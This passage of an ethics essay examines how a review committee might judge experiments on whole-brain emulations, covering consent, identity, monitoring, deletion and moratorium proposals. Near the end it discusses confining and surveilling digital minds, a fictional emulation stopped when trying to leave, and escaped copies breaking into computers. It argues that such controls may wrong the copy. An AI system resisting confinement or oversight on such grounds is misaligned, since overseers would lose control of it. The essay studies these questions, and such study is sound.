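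Even if a court decided that the copy was the donor, the laboratory wouldn't gain much. Contracts for personal services usually end when the person providing them dies, and courts generally won't force anyone to do personal work, though they may award damages. The copy could also argue that if it owes the donor's work, it should have her house and savings. If the laboratory claims the donor's work from the copy, it can't reasonably refuse to pay the copy on the grounds that it is software. If there were three copies, the court would also have to decide whether each owed the full amount of work and which one got the house.

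A contract would be a better way to bind the laboratory. The donor could have the laboratory promise to run no more than three copies, to tell the copies the truth about the date, and to stop when they ask. Many legal systems let a contract benefit someone who didn't sign it, although an emulation would probably need a human to enforce it.

### What each view of identity permits

The table applies each view to the example protocol, assuming the donor agreed to every part of it. The original form, which mentioned only "computer modelling", would not cover the copies on any of these views.

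| View of identity | Waking the three copies | Experimenting for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The copy is somebody new (biological view) | The donor's consent doesn't cover it. The laboratory needs another justification for creating somebody | At most minimal-risk tests, until the copy agrees to more |
| The donor survives as all three (Parfit's relation R) | The donor's consent covers it | Allowed until a copy objects, and then only for the others |
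| The donor survives as the closest later being | The donor's consent covers a single copy, but probably not three started together | For one copy, allowed until it objects. For three, each must agree for itself |
| The copies are three instances of one person | The donor's consent arguably covers it | Each copy must agree for itself, since each would feel its own pain |

A committee that can't decide between these views can still require the laboratory to stop experimenting on any copy that objects, because the donor can't overrule the copy's objection under any of them.

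Even people who believe that a person can survive as an emulation may disagree about whether archiving a copy is enough. According to McKenzie and colleagues, some supporters of emulation think that each branch immediately becomes a separate person, so ending it would be a death. Others think that identity consists mainly of memories, so creating and deleting branches could be acceptable if the memories last. Storage would satisfy those who care about memories, but those who think of each copy as a separate person would want to know whether anyone will ever restart it.

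The donor's consent is weakest as a justification for the 12 test runs. An incomplete model may lack most of her memories and character, so even on a psychological view of identity, it is doubtful that the model would be her. Nobody can predict from her values what it would agree to, and it may not understand if the staff ask for its consent. So the committee should allow the runs only if the laboratory can keep the risk to the level we accept in research on patients who can't consent and won't benefit.

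## What would protect the emulation during and after the study?

People who can't consent to research depend on the conditions that others set for it. The 12 test runs can't consent at any point, and the three full copies can't until somebody asks them. The committee needs conditions that an inspector could check. A promise to treat emulations humanely wouldn't help much, because nobody could tell when the laboratory had broken it. Sandberg, whose rule is to treat an emulation like its original, has suggested several such conditions, all of which have drawbacks.

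### Animals and partial models first

Sandberg expects researchers to start with animals whose nervous systems are well understood, such as pond snails and fruit flies, and then move to mice, according to Inverse's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One*. A committee could require this order. It might refuse to approve any human emulation until emulated mice had behaved like living mice for several months, with no unexplained signs of distress.

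Researchers can record a living mouse's brain, emulate it and compare the two, which the laboratory in the example protocol can't do with its donor. But Sandberg points out in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* that simulated animals can't replace real ones in experiments until the simulations are accurate, and that making them accurate will probably require animal experiments. Even a perfect emulated mouse wouldn't show whether a human model handled language or dread of the future correctly.

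Partial human models would come next. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg describes signs that might show an emulated animal isn't conscious. If its electrical activity looked nothing like the real animal's, the simulation would not be close. If the activity looked like an epileptic seizure, there would probably still be no consciousness, but the researchers would be getting "closer to something that might be worrisome". The laboratory could therefore enlarge a partial model in steps and stop for review as soon as its activity began to resemble that of a sleeping or waking brain. But the model also becomes scientifically useful at that point, so the staff will badly want to continue.

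### The versions that the laboratory throws away

Programmers have to fill in the numbers that a scan leaves open and choose the timestep, the interval of simulated time between updates. Linssen and Koene explain that halving the timestep typically doubles the computing, but that too long a timestep can make neurons fire together when they shouldn't. Other settings control how finely the model divides each neuron and how precisely the computer stores each number. Nobody knows in advance which values are good enough, so engineers run versions with different values, compare them and discard the worse ones.

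The 12 test runs would be just enough to try three timesteps with four levels of neuron detail. Adding a third setting with two possible values would take 24 runs, and trying every combination of ten two-value settings would take 1,024. Engineers can search without trying every combination, but a committee should still suspect that 12 is too low and require the laboratory to seek approval again before a thirteenth run.

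Linssen and Koene propose two sets of tests for choosing between versions. One measures the network's activity, such as how often neurons fire, how synchronised they are, and how they respond to a stimulus. The other uses ordinary psychological tests, such as finding a way through a maze, recalling personal memories, or naming the ink colour when the word "red" appears in green. The network tests may need only a short burst of activity. But a version has to be awake to take a memory test, and one that can do that is much more likely to be able to suffer. So the laboratory should use the network tests to reject as many versions as possible before it wakes any of them.

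Both sets of tests measure how closely the emulation matches its original, not how well it performs. If the donor was dyslexic, her emulation should be too. In the example protocol nobody tested the donor, so the laboratory might keep the version that performs best and discard the one most like her. A committee should require the donor to take the tests while she is alive. Linssen and Koene call a comprehensive set of tests "necessary, but not sufficient", though, and researchers haven't agreed on one.

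Koene (2025), in *From Structure to Self*, lists the discarding of imperfect emulations among the key ethical issues in the field. An engineer might record a failed version as one line in a log. A committee should ask for more:

1. Which parts of the brain did it include, and did it have cycles of sleep and waking?
2. How long did it run, in its own time?
3. Could it have shown distress, and did anybody look?
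4. What was wrong with it, and would a shorter run or a smaller model have revealed the same fault?
5. Did the laboratory save its final state or delete it, and who decided?

The laboratory should answer these questions before it starts the next version. Otherwise it could repeat the same painful mistake 12 times.

### Taking away the pain

Sandberg told Live Science that researchers might give emulated animals virtual painkillers, or build the animals without pain systems. He thinks virtual painkillers could be much better than real ones, because programmers can "literally leave out the signals that would correspond to pain".

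As Ars Technica notes, this assumes that pain is the only way to suffer. A human copy could also be frightened, lonely or bored. If engineers turn down a circuit and the copy stops screaming, it may still be in distress but unable to show it, like a surgical patient who wakes under a drug that paralyses the muscles.

Preventing pain through the virtual body would be safer than changing the brain model. The laboratory designs that body, so it can leave out injuries and toothache while the copy can still feel and report anything else that goes wrong. This wouldn't prevent pain that starts in the brain model itself, as phantom limb pain may in people. If the engineers have to change the brain model, somebody else should judge whether they have removed the pain or only stopped the copy from reporting it. Removing the donor's pain system would also make the copy less faithful and useless for testing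 painkillers.

### A body and somewhere to live

A badly designed virtual body could frighten the copy. If the body failed to signal that its lungs had filled, for example, the copy might feel that it was suffocating. The laboratory can have living volunteers test the virtual surroundings, but they would not detect this kind of fault because they would still be breathing with their own lungs.

Sandberg also warns that a virtual world might be too boring. United Nations rules on the treatment of prisoners prohibit solitary confinement for more than 15 days in a row. A copy running at ten times human speed and left alone would pass that limit after 36 hours of laboratory time.

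It isn't obvious who could keep the copy company. The staff would seem to talk at a tenth of normal speed. Giving it simulated friends would be cruel unless it knew they were simulated. The other two copies could talk at its speed, but letting them meet might spoil the experiment, and some people would hate living with duplicates of themselves. The best option is probably to slow the copy to normal speed for part of every day so it can talk to people it knows.

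### Thirty days on whose clock?

A reviewer who reads "30 days" will think of a short study, not of 900 days of experience, 300 for each copy. Ordinary laboratory routines would also mean something different to a copy:

| On the laboratory's clock | For each copy |
|---|---|
| 20 minutes to answer an alarm | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| A night, from 5 p.m. to 9 a.m. | Almost a week |
| A weekend, from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday | Almost 27 days |
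| A week between safety reports | 70 days |

Linssen and Koene write that an operator with enough computing power could run an emulation at almost any speed. Ars Technica mentions emulations running a million times faster than people. At that speed, each copy could live for about 82,000 years in the same 30 days if the protocol limited calendar time but not speed. In Bradley and Saad's story about Emma, one stage of testing takes just under two calendar years, which is about 10 million years for her.

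The committee should limit the total subjective days and set a maximum speed. Running a copy more slowly gives people time to notice when something is wrong, but it doesn't reduce what the copy goes through if the experiment still needs 300 days of its life. At normal speed, those 300 days would take only ten months. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg asks whether emulations should have a right to live in real time. Even if they have no such right, normal speed seems a reasonable requirement for a first experiment on a human mind.

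### Refusing, monitoring and stopping

A copy needs a way to stop the experiment even if it can't speak. The laboratory could offer several simple signals, such as pressing a virtual button or keeping the eyes shut, and let the copy practise by using them to turn off music. If the copy can't manage any of them, staff should treat it as a patient who can't communicate, and not take its silence as agreement.

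The staff might also treat a refusal as a fault to repair. The company that owns Emma responds to her undesirable choices with "memory erasure, parameter tweaks, and more testing". It also tricks her into thinking she has escaped, to see what she will do. A committee should forbid the laboratory from altering a copy, or returning it to an earlier state, in response to a refusal. The stop signal must also be real every time, because a copy that has pressed a fake button once has no reason to press another.

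The monitor should be someone the laboratory doesn't employ and can't dismiss, with the power to pause a run without asking first. Large drug trials already have independent boards that examine the results as they come in. But the three copies would together live through 720 hours a day, and watching all of it at normal speed would take 90 people working eight-hour shifts. Software would have to do most of the monitoring, and nobody yet knows how to make it detect distress in a particular emulated brain.

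Monitoring also intrudes on the copy's privacy. Linssen and Koene point out that outsiders could fairly easily decode an emulation's memories and mental states, since they would have access to all its neural activity. Bradley and Saad count constant surveillance as one of the wrongs done to Emma. A fair compromise would be to have the software look only for signs of distress and let the monitor read further after an alarm.

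The computer should pause the run as soon as an alarm goes off, and any discussion should come afterwards. The alarm can be very sensitive even though this would cause false alarms, because the copy wouldn't experience the pause and the laboratory would lose only time. An alarm from one copy should pause all three, because they come from the same scan and may have the same fault. The protocol should define the trigger in advance, for example as "ten subjective minutes of activity like that recorded when the copy last reported severe pain", because a term like "serious distress" leaves too much room for argument.

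### Keeping the copies out of other people's hands

None of these conditions would protect a stolen copy. Sandberg, quoted by Chomanski, warns that an emulation's mental states "can be erased or changed by anybody with access to the system", and that somebody could copy the emulation undetected. Linssen and Koene imagine a computer virus that tortures an emulation until someone pays a ransom.

The raw scan would be hard to steal because it is so big. Sending 2 zettabytes at a terabyte per second would take more than 60 years. But the finished model might be far smaller. If it had 100 trillion synapses and used ten bytes for each, it would take up 1,000 terabytes, which a thief could send at the same rate in about 17 minutes.

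A committee could require computers with no outside connection, encryption keys that no single person holds, and a log of every copy started. But isolating the computers would also cut the copy off from its friends and make the outside monitor's job harder. Backups would protect a copy from a fire in the building, but each backup could also be stolen.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that open emulation technology would be safer if people can keep the computers secure, but might be more dangerous if they can't. They tentatively favour open scientific methods and open-source software. The laboratory could release its code so that outsiders can look for weaknesses, but still keep the scan and the copies locked away.

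### Do identical copies count separately?

If all three copies lived exactly the same 300 days, it isn't obvious that the experiment would contain 900 days of experience. *Replication Ethics* (Kent, 2019) discusses a version of this problem in which the repeated lives are good ones. Alice is 21 and dying, and there is just time to scan her brain. Somebody could then either give her the same good life many times, on sealed computers that provide identical surroundings, or give many dying people one good life each.

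Kent describes two intuitions against running Alice's life again. One, "replication futility", is that a repeat adds no value. The other, "replication inferiority", is that it adds less than giving a life to somebody new. He finds it hard to escape the feeling that creating a billion identical Alices would be less good than creating a billion different people.

There is also an argument for futility. If experience depends only on how a system processes information, two machines doing exactly the same processing might produce only one experience. Even counting the machines can be hard because, as Kent notes, one could imagine subdividing every wire in a computer and calling the result several computers running in parallel.

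These ideas are much less convincing when applied to pain. If the repeated runs amount to one experience, a laboratory that had tortured Alice for an hour could run the same hour another thousand times without doing more harm, which few people would accept.

In the example protocol, the copies wouldn't stay identical, because they would talk to different people and might receive different drugs. If their inputs and lives were identical, their results would be too, and the laboratory would have little reason to run three. If they shared their first ten subjective days and then diverged, counting the shared days once would give 10 + 3 × 290 = 880 days, barely less than the 900 from counting each copy's days separately.

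Kent adds that tiny differences shouldn't matter much. If a second identical life has no value, a life that differs only by a slightly altered shade of red should have hardly any. A laboratory could use this to argue that three similar copies count as little more than one, but the difference between a copy given Alzheimer's disease and a healthy one isn't tiny. The committee should count all 900 days. Doing so could overestimate the harm by at most a factor of three, whereas counting only one copy could ignore 600 days of somebody's life.

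### Pausing, archiving and deleting

Pausing stops the program and saves its exact state, so the copy could detect the gap only from outside evidence, such as a clock. Surgeons already do something similar to people. *Killed by Bad Philosophy* describes an operation, in limited use since the late 1950s, in which they cool a patient's brain until all patterned activity between its neurons stops for up to an hour. Hundreds of reports describe patients who led high-functioning lives afterwards. Stopping a mind completely therefore needn't kill it, as long as someone restarts it.

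The surgeons intend to wake their patient, but the example protocol archives all three copies with no date for restarting them. If nobody ever restarts a copy, it seems no better off than if it had been deleted. Archiving does at least let people correct a mistake. BioEdge asks whether emulations could demand a right to be run from time to time.

Sandberg also describes "partial deaths", in which an emulation is destroyed and then restored from a backup without its latest memories. If the laboratory deleted a copy on day 30 and restored it from a day-20 backup, the copy would lose 100 subjective days. If only the original scan remained, it would lose all 300. The publisher's announcement of Sandberg's paper, *Can software suffer?*, includes the question of what happens if we "kill" one version and leave others running. The others don't have that version's memories of the experiment, so those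 memories are lost even if all the versions are the same person.

Sandberg leaves open whether an emulation could volunteer for a very painful or lethal experiment, knowing that a backup would replace it. A committee should not allow this. The restored copy wouldn't remember the pain, but the pain would still have happened, and the laboratory would have erased the emulation best able to describe it.

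| Act | What it amounts to | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing with a restart date | An interruption, like a general anaesthetic | The copy, or the monitor in an emergency |
| Archiving with no restart date | An interruption that may turn into a death | The copy, or an independent guardian if it can't decide |
| Deleting a copy but keeping an earlier backup | The loss of everything since the backup | The copy alone |
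| Deleting a copy and all its backups | A death, if the copy was somebody | The copy, after repeated requests and an independent assessment |

None of these is what we normally mean by withdrawing from a study, since a volunteer who withdraws goes home. For a copy, withdrawing should mean that the experiments stop and the copy keeps running. A copy that says it doesn't want to take part hasn't asked the staff to switch it off.

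Some copies may want to die. Linssen and Koene compare stopping an emulation and destroying its backups, at its request, to euthanasia. The laboratory would first have to find out whether a fault in the model had made the copy depressed. The engineers might be able to correct the fault, but they should offer the change as a treatment the copy can refuse, rather than adjust the copy until it stops asking.

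A failed test version may be unable to ask for anything. The laboratory could say that deleting it was merciful, which Bradley and Saad consider the company's most promising defence for destroying early versions of Emma. But it would then be admitting that it made something whose existence was worse than death. Sandberg is unsure whether researchers could store a brain-damaged emulation and try to make a better one. Storage seems the right default, although starting again from the scan won't help the damaged version unless somebody later repairs it.

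### After the 30 days

The Declaration of Helsinki requires the people running a clinical trial to arrange in advance for participants to continue receiving a treatment they still need. For an emulation, the equivalent would be arranging for its computer to keep running after the study.

Suppose running one copy at normal speed costs $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. A fund earning 3% a year after inflation would need about $12 million to pay for this indefinitely, or $36.5 million for all three copies. Running the copies at a tenth of normal speed might cut the bill by 90%, but their friends would then seem to age ten times as fast. The laboratory should put the money in an independent trust before it starts, because start-ups can go bankrupt. Linssen and Koene also want the law to establish who is liable for faults that date from the upload, and for damage caused by running an emulation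 for too long at too little detail. The trust should therefore cover repairs as well.

They suggest that the law could give emulated people ownership of the hardware they run on, just as we own our bodies. Until it does, the trust could own the computer for the copy's benefit. The copy still couldn't move elsewhere if its model worked only on the laboratory's specialised chips. A committee should therefore ask the laboratory to show, perhaps with an emulated mouse, that another organisation could run the model.

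The copy should be free to move to a new host. When the company tells Emma what she is, she says she would prefer to leave, and its security system stops her. Bradley and Saad compare this to imprisoning an innocent person. If a laboratory worries that a mind that can duplicate itself and think at high speed is dangerous, or that other computers may be easier to break into, it has reason to limit the copy's speed, forbid it to duplicate itself and choose its new host carefully, but it doesn't need to remain the copy's owner. If the laboratory believes that no copy could ever safely leave, it should tell the committee so at the start, because it is then asking for permission to create a prisoner.

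## On what grounds could a committee approve or refuse?

Even if the laboratory promised all of this, a committee would still have to decide whether to approve the study. There is no law on how to judge an emulation study, so the members would probably start with the tests they use for research on people. The example protocol fails most of those tests. A better protocol could pass, depending largely on whether the members think the laboratory must justify creating a mind or the committee must justify forbidding it.

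### The tests that committees already use

In the United States, section 46.111 of the Common Rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020) sets conditions for approval that cover consent, risk and the fair selection of subjects. The study must have a sound design that exposes nobody to unnecessary risk, and the board may weigh the remaining risks against any benefit to the subjects and the importance of the knowledge sought.

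The scientific value of an emulation study could be high, because most treatments for brain diseases that work in animals fail in people, and nobody can do very risky experiments on a living human brain. But the results of a simulated drug trial depend on a programmer correctly entering what the drug does to neurons, since the model calculates the effects on memory and behaviour from that. In the example protocol, the laboratory also has no recordings from the donor to check the model against, so if a copy's memory improved, the staff couldn't tell whether the drug had worked or the model was faulty. A committee could refuse on that ground alone, since an experiment that can't produce a reliable result isn't worth any risk.

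The laboratory would also have to show that a less harmful method wouldn't be enough. One alternative is the brain organoid, but Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Earp point out in *When to create embryos or organoids for research* (2025) that organoids develop irregularly and lack normal blood vessels, which limits them to a few millimetres. An organoid also can't recall a name or a face, so it is a poor substitute for studying how a drug affects memory. But a lot of research on Alzheimer's disease concerns particular cells and circuits, and a model of part of the brain might be enough for that, so the committee should ask why the laboratory needs to model the whole brain.

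Weighing risks against benefits looks like the easiest test to pass, but a large benefit shouldn't make up for missing consent. Suppose a new treatment would spare people a total of a million years of severe illness, and the study raises the chance of finding it by one in 10,000. The expected benefit is 100 years, and the three copies would have about two and a half years of experience between them. Even if they suffered throughout, the benefit would be about 40 times as large as the harm. But the same calculation would favour giving Alzheimer's disease to three unwilling prisoners, and research ethics exists largely to stop people from reasoning like this.

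Fair selection is a problem for almost any medical study on emulations, because the copies would take all the risk and people with biological brains would get the benefit. A copy, for example, won't develop Alzheimer's disease unless the donor already had it or somebody gives it the disease. The laboratory would be using copies mainly because it can do things to them that nobody would let it do to patients.

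The protocol also fails the consent test, because the donor agreed only to "computer modelling" and a copy can't consent before it exists.

### Greely's dilemma

A more accurate model would improve the laboratory's science but make the ethics harder. Greely, the law professor who doubts that broad consent covers organoids, calls this the dilemma of "human brain surrogates". Researchers build substitutes because ethical rules limit what they can do to living human brains. The closer a substitute comes to a human brain, the more researchers can learn from it, and the stronger the case for giving it the same protection.

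Greely lists four kinds of human brain surrogate, none of them digital: genetically edited animals, animals with human brain cells, organoids, and living tissue taken from human brains. In *The Ethics of "Human Brain Surrogates"*, Neuroskeptic quotes his definition of them as "simulacrums of living human brains that are not inside living human beings". Neuroskeptic takes this to mean living tissue, but a brain emulation fits the wording better than a genetically edited animal does.

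The dilemma is worse for emulation than for organoids. An organoid without blood vessels stops growing long before it resembles a whole brain, but an emulation has no such limit and is meant to resemble one.

Researchers could easily miss the point at which a simulation begins to raise ethical problems. Bradley and Saad mention a team that used a supercomputer to simulate the brain networks involved in Parkinson's disease. The team remarked in passing that virtual interventions, unlike experiments on people, have no limits. That view is reasonable for a crude model but could be badly wrong for one accurate enough to replace a patient.

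However, usefulness and moral status don't have to increase at the same rate. A very accurate model of the visual system might teach scientists a lot and feel nothing. Porsdam Mann and colleagues similarly argue that, if moral status depends on present capacities, researchers could study embryonic brain tissue before consciousness is likely to arise. They think consciousness is unlikely before the 24th week of pregnancy, but they warn against too much confidence, because doctors once believed that newborn babies felt no pain. A model of an adult's whole brain has no such early period, since the donor was fully conscious, but a committee could approve models of parts of the brain.

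A committee's decision can also depend on what it thinks gives a being moral status. If moral status comes from being biologically human, the committee would forbid research on an embryo but allow it on a digital copy of a person, even one that could beg for the experiment to stop. If moral status comes from present capacities, the committee would do the reverse. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* supports the second view with the principle that two beings can deserve different moral consideration only if they differ in some relevant way. If a copy can think and suffer as the donor did, it is hard to see why being made of silicon should be a relevant difference.

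### If the copy's life is worth living

The laboratory might reply that it can't harm a copy by creating it. Philosophers call the puzzle behind this reply the non-identity problem. In a well-known example from Parfit, a 14-year-old girl decides to have a baby and gives it a poor start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different child, so this child can't complain that waiting would have been better for it. The laboratory's version would go like this:

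1. An act harms somebody only if it makes them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
2. Without the study, the copy would never have existed.
3. Having a life worth living is no worse than never existing.
4. So if the copy's life is worth living, the laboratory doesn't harm it by creating it for the study.

Suppose a copy is content for 240 of its 300 subjective days, in distress for the other 60, and glad on the whole to have lived. The laboratory would argue that the experiment had no victim.

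The argument is partly right. A committee can't refuse just because a copy would have some bad weeks, since every child has those too. But the argument covers only creating the copy. Once the copy exists, the laboratory can either leave it alone or give it Alzheimer's disease, and the disease would make it worse off.

The laboratory might answer that it would never have started the copy without the experiment. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who accept money to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave. The child would not otherwise exist, and its life may be worth living, but the couple have still done something terrible. Starting a copy only to experiment on it looks similar.

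Bradley and Saad also allow for wrongs that harm nobody, such as taking an undue risk that happens to turn out well. Starting a copy without knowing whether it will wake in agony seems to be one such wrong. Good intentions wouldn't remove the risk because, as Chomanski notes, someone with this much power over another being may know too little to help it.

Some people also object to the purpose of creating the copy. Porsdam Mann and colleagues discuss the Kantian objection that anyone who creates an embryo for research treats a potential person merely as a means. They reply that many places already let researchers use embryos left over from fertility treatment, which also treats them as a means. This reply is fair for embryos, which can't mind what happens to them at that stage. The objection is much stronger against emulation, because a copy can mind what happens to it.

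The non-identity argument is also weaker for copies than for children. If the 14-year-old waits, she will have a different child, but a laboratory that waits six months to repair the model's pain circuits can still start a copy from the same scan, with the same memories and character. A copy that woke in agony could therefore complain, with some justification, that it might have had a better start.

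The argument may not cover the 12 test runs. If an incomplete version experiences only fear and confusion, its life isn't worth living, so the third premise doesn't apply.

A committee has to establish whether the research exposes its subjects to unnecessary risk, and it can't do this by comparing their lives with never having existed. The American rules on research with children make no exception for a child whom the researchers helped to conceive. A committee would refuse a fertility clinic that asked for such an exception, even if the children were otherwise happy.

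### What researchers may do to children

Children are the closest comparison, because researchers can enrol them, before they are old enough to consent, in some studies that won't help them. A board can approve a study with more than minimal risk if it offers the child a direct benefit. Without that benefit, the limits described earlier apply. If the risk is slightly above minimal, the study must also give the child an experience "reasonably commensurate" with what the child already goes through or can expect, according to an archived HHS summary. A blood test could qualify for a child who often has them, but waking up inside a computer isn't commensurate with anything the donor went through.

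If a study fails these tests, the board can't approve it but can refer it to the Secretary of Health and Human Services. To do so under section 46.407 (eCFR, *Research not otherwise approvable*), the board must find that the study gives researchers a reasonable opportunity to better understand, prevent or ease "a serious problem affecting the health or welfare of children". The Secretary then consults experts in fields such as medicine, ethics and law, and the public can comment.

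The department can conduct or fund the study if the Secretary decides that it meets the ordinary tests after all. If it doesn't, the Secretary must determine that it offers the opportunity the board found, and that the researchers will follow sound ethical principles and seek the children's assent and their parents' permission. The eCFR sets out a similar route for research on pregnant women, fetuses and newborn babies.

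A copy of an adult isn't a child in law, so a board couldn't send the example protocol to the Secretary under section 46.407. The section is still a useful comparison, because even the Secretary can approve the extra risk to children only in research that could help solve a problem affecting children. A laboratory couldn't use this route to give healthy eight-year-olds Alzheimer's disease, even if the results might save many older people.

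By analogy, copies should take on extra risk only to help solve a problem that affects emulations. The example protocol would fail, because it is meant to help people with biological brains. A study of how to tell when an emulation is in pain might pass.

The analogy may even make the case for emulation experiments look stronger than it is. One of the best reasons for research on children is that sick children already exist, and without the research doctors would have to give them medicines that nobody had tested on children. That reason doesn't apply to emulations, because none exist that need treatment, and nobody will need to learn how to care for one unless somebody creates it.

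### Refusal for now

Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, proposes a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He argues that we should never risk increasing the total amount of suffering without a very good reason, and that conscious machines could one day far outnumber people. We can't calculate the risk because we have no good theory of consciousness or suffering, and he thinks it is unethical to take such a large risk without being able to calculate it. The ban would be accompanied by research into what suffering is, and governments could end the ban early or extend it depending on the results.

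One advantage of refusal is that it can't hurt the copy. Metzinger observes that possible people who don't yet exist do not suffer, and a stored scan is at most a possible person. The people who lose are the patients the research might have helped and the donors who hoped to live again.

Metzinger also gives four conditions that he thinks any system must meet to suffer. They include being conscious and having a conscious model of oneself, so that the pain feels like one's own. If engineers blocked any of the four, the system couldn't suffer. This might be a good way to design a safe robot, but it is little help with emulation. The donor met every condition that suffering requires, so blocking one in the copy would make it less like her.

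*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues that Metzinger's argument is unsound because it rests on a category error. That objection may have some force when the argument is about conscious machines in general, but it is harder to make when the argument is about a model designed to reproduce the workings of a human brain.

Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, argue that banning this research would leave us ignorant when we most need to know more. Companies may create conscious systems by accident while trying to make AI more capable, and research could show them how to avoid it. The designers of one AI architecture, the Perceiver, unintentionally included some elements of a global workspace, the feature that one leading theory identifies with consciousness. This is a good argument about AI, but it doesn't apply well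 to emulation, because slicing, scanning and reconstructing a human brain has to be done deliberately.

*Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* (2026) raises a harder problem for the moratorium, which is how to do the research needed to establish consciousness without harming subjects who might be conscious. Metzinger himself admits that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering may be what first causes it. Some of this research can use living volunteers, who can consent and describe what they feel, but they can't tell us whether a program feels anything.

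The ban would have little effect on human emulation, since most estimates put the first one decades away and the ban would end in 2050, only 24 years from now. It would hold back animal emulation much more. Anyone who takes seriously the chance that an emulated mouse is conscious would have to stop Eon's mouse project, and would lose some of the best evidence about whether a human emulation could be made safely.

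### Approval in stages

Sandberg's approach, which starts with simple animals and treats each emulation like its original, would let that evidence accumulate. Butlin and Lappas propose that an organisation should build a possibly conscious system only if doing so contributes significantly to understanding AI consciousness and preventing mistreatment, and if the organisation has effective ways to minimise suffering. They also recommend that it understand its existing systems before building new ones, add capacities gradually, and consult outside experts about whether to continue.

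Butlin and Lappas borrow the principles of replacement, reduction and refinement from animal research. For an emulation study, this could mean using a simpler model where one is sufficient, running fewer copies for less time, and changing the procedure so that it hurts less. But they also say researchers should ask whether a system is likely to have rights more like a human's or an animal's, and whether it can consent. A copy of a human should get the protections we give to humans, so reducing the experiment from three unwilling copies to one would not be enough.

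Butlin and Lappas wrote about AI in general, and Lappas has some interest in the research continuing because he is affiliated with Conscium, a company that works on machine consciousness. Still, their test fits emulation well and leads to much the same conclusion as the rules on children, which is that the first minds researchers create should help protect later ones.

This is hard on people with Alzheimer's disease, because a study that only tested a drug would have to wait. But Butlin and Lappas accept a study with two aims if the researchers take extra care that the second aim doesn't distract them from the risks. A single copy that agreed to harmless memory tests could teach the laboratory about both memory and the copy's welfare.

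The main weakness of staging is that a committee has to judge after each stage whether the emulation suffered, and nobody knows how to tell. If an emulated mouse finds its way through a maze exactly as the living one did, the model is probably accurate, but it might feel nothing or a great deal. Staging is therefore better at preventing broken emulations than at showing whether good ones can suffer. Bradley and Saad would be stricter. They think there is a strong presumption against creating such minds and that we should delay until the ethical problems are solved, though they don't claim that solving them is impossible.

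### The donor's freedom to try

*The Ethics of Exponential Life Extension through Brain Preservation* (Cerullo, 2016) starts from the patient's rights instead. Cerullo holds that people die only when the information in their brains is irreversibly lost. On this view, someone with a well-preserved brain isn't yet dead, and preservation followed by emulation is a life-saving medical procedure. He argues that patients have a right to choose such procedures, so only serious harm to society could justify denying them that choice. Cerullo, who wrote the paper for the Brain Preservation Foundation, considers unequal access, overpopulation, pressure on people to sign up and fewer opportunities for the young, and concludes that none is serious enough.

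The argument is attractive because we often let dying people try treatments that will probably fail. Suppose a donor accepts the median estimate from the survey of American doctors, which gives a 25.5% chance that preservation keeps enough of her for revival. She also thinks there is an even chance that the laboratory's model will be accurate, and an even chance that an accurate copy would be her. Her chance of survival is then 0.255 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. These odds are guesses, but 6% is a lot to somebody who would otherwise certainly die, and it seems presumptuous for a committee to tell her it isn't worth having.

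However, the other 94% includes more than ordinary death. A copy might wake up damaged or terrified, or as somebody else who never agreed to this. People who are revived badly could be much worse off than if they had refused preservation, although Cerullo is right that people who are never revived would be no worse off. None of the social harms he considers is a harm to the emulation itself.

He also assumes that trials have shown that preservation works and that the patient is right to expect to survive. His confidence about the science looks less justified now. In 2016 he cited the Human Brain Project's aim of emulating a complete mouse brain within five years, but ten years later nobody has done it.

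A patient's right to choose is a much better reason to allow preservation than to allow the first run of an emulation. Preserving a brain after death can't hurt a copy, and it lets the donor be emulated later if others find that emulation is safe. Cerullo himself says preserved people have plenty of time. A committee can therefore respect the donor's freedom and still make her wait to be emulated.

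### Danger to other people

A committee would also have to consider whether the copies could harm anyone else. A copy starts out no cleverer than its donor, but three copies running at ten times normal speed could do roughly as much thinking as 30 people. The larger danger is that there would soon be more copies. Bradley and Saad note that an emulation would take vastly more computing power to develop than to run, so an owner with enough computing power to develop one could run many. A thousand copies at a thousand times normal speed would do as much thinking as a million people, and the copies would all share the same opinions and possibly the same grievances.

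The Common Rule gives boards little help with the danger an escaped copy could pose to others. Its tests concern risks to subjects, and a copy that broke into a bank's computers would be a risk to strangers. Under the rule, boards should also ignore the long-range effects of applying knowledge gained from the research, though an escape during the study would be a direct result of the research. An American board that wanted to refuse a study because of the risk of escape might have to rely on its institution's own policies.

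Protecting strangers can also mean mistreating the copy. Bradley and Saad argue that the usual ways of making a powerful AI system safe, such as confining it, watching it constantly and changing its goals, would seriously wrong a system that merits moral consideration. But running one copy at normal speed, and forbidding it to duplicate itself, would make it both less dangerous and easier to look after. If the staff wouldn't feel safe without deceiving a copy or erasing its memory, the committee should refuse, because mistreatment would be part of the plan.

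### Three verdicts on the example protocol

A committee would refuse the example protocol under all three positions, but the changes that would win approval are very different.

| Position | Why the protocol fails | Amendment that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal for now (Metzinger) | The test runs and the three copies knowingly risk creating a mind that suffers | Map the wiring and run nothing |
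| Approval in stages (Sandberg) | The laboratory goes straight to human copies, with no results from animals | Emulate mice successfully first, then ask to run one human copy at normal speed to learn how to recognise and prevent distress |
| The donor's freedom (Cerullo) | The donor never chose emulation, and storage after 30 days isn't survival | Get the donor's explicit consent to emulation, and fund one copy to keep running after the study, with experiments only if it agrees |

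Metzinger might object even to the amended protocol, since mapping a brain's wiring as a step towards emulation is arguably research aimed at artificial consciousness. A committee could meet this objection by approving the map for ordinary brain research and requiring a new application before anyone runs an emulation based on it.

The 12 test runs are hard to justify on any of the three positions. A donor might accept them for a chance to survive, but if an incomplete version isn't her, she would be consenting to somebody else's suffering. Under staged approval, the runs could go ahead only if the laboratory used parts of the brain, or bursts of activity too short for a mind to become conscious.

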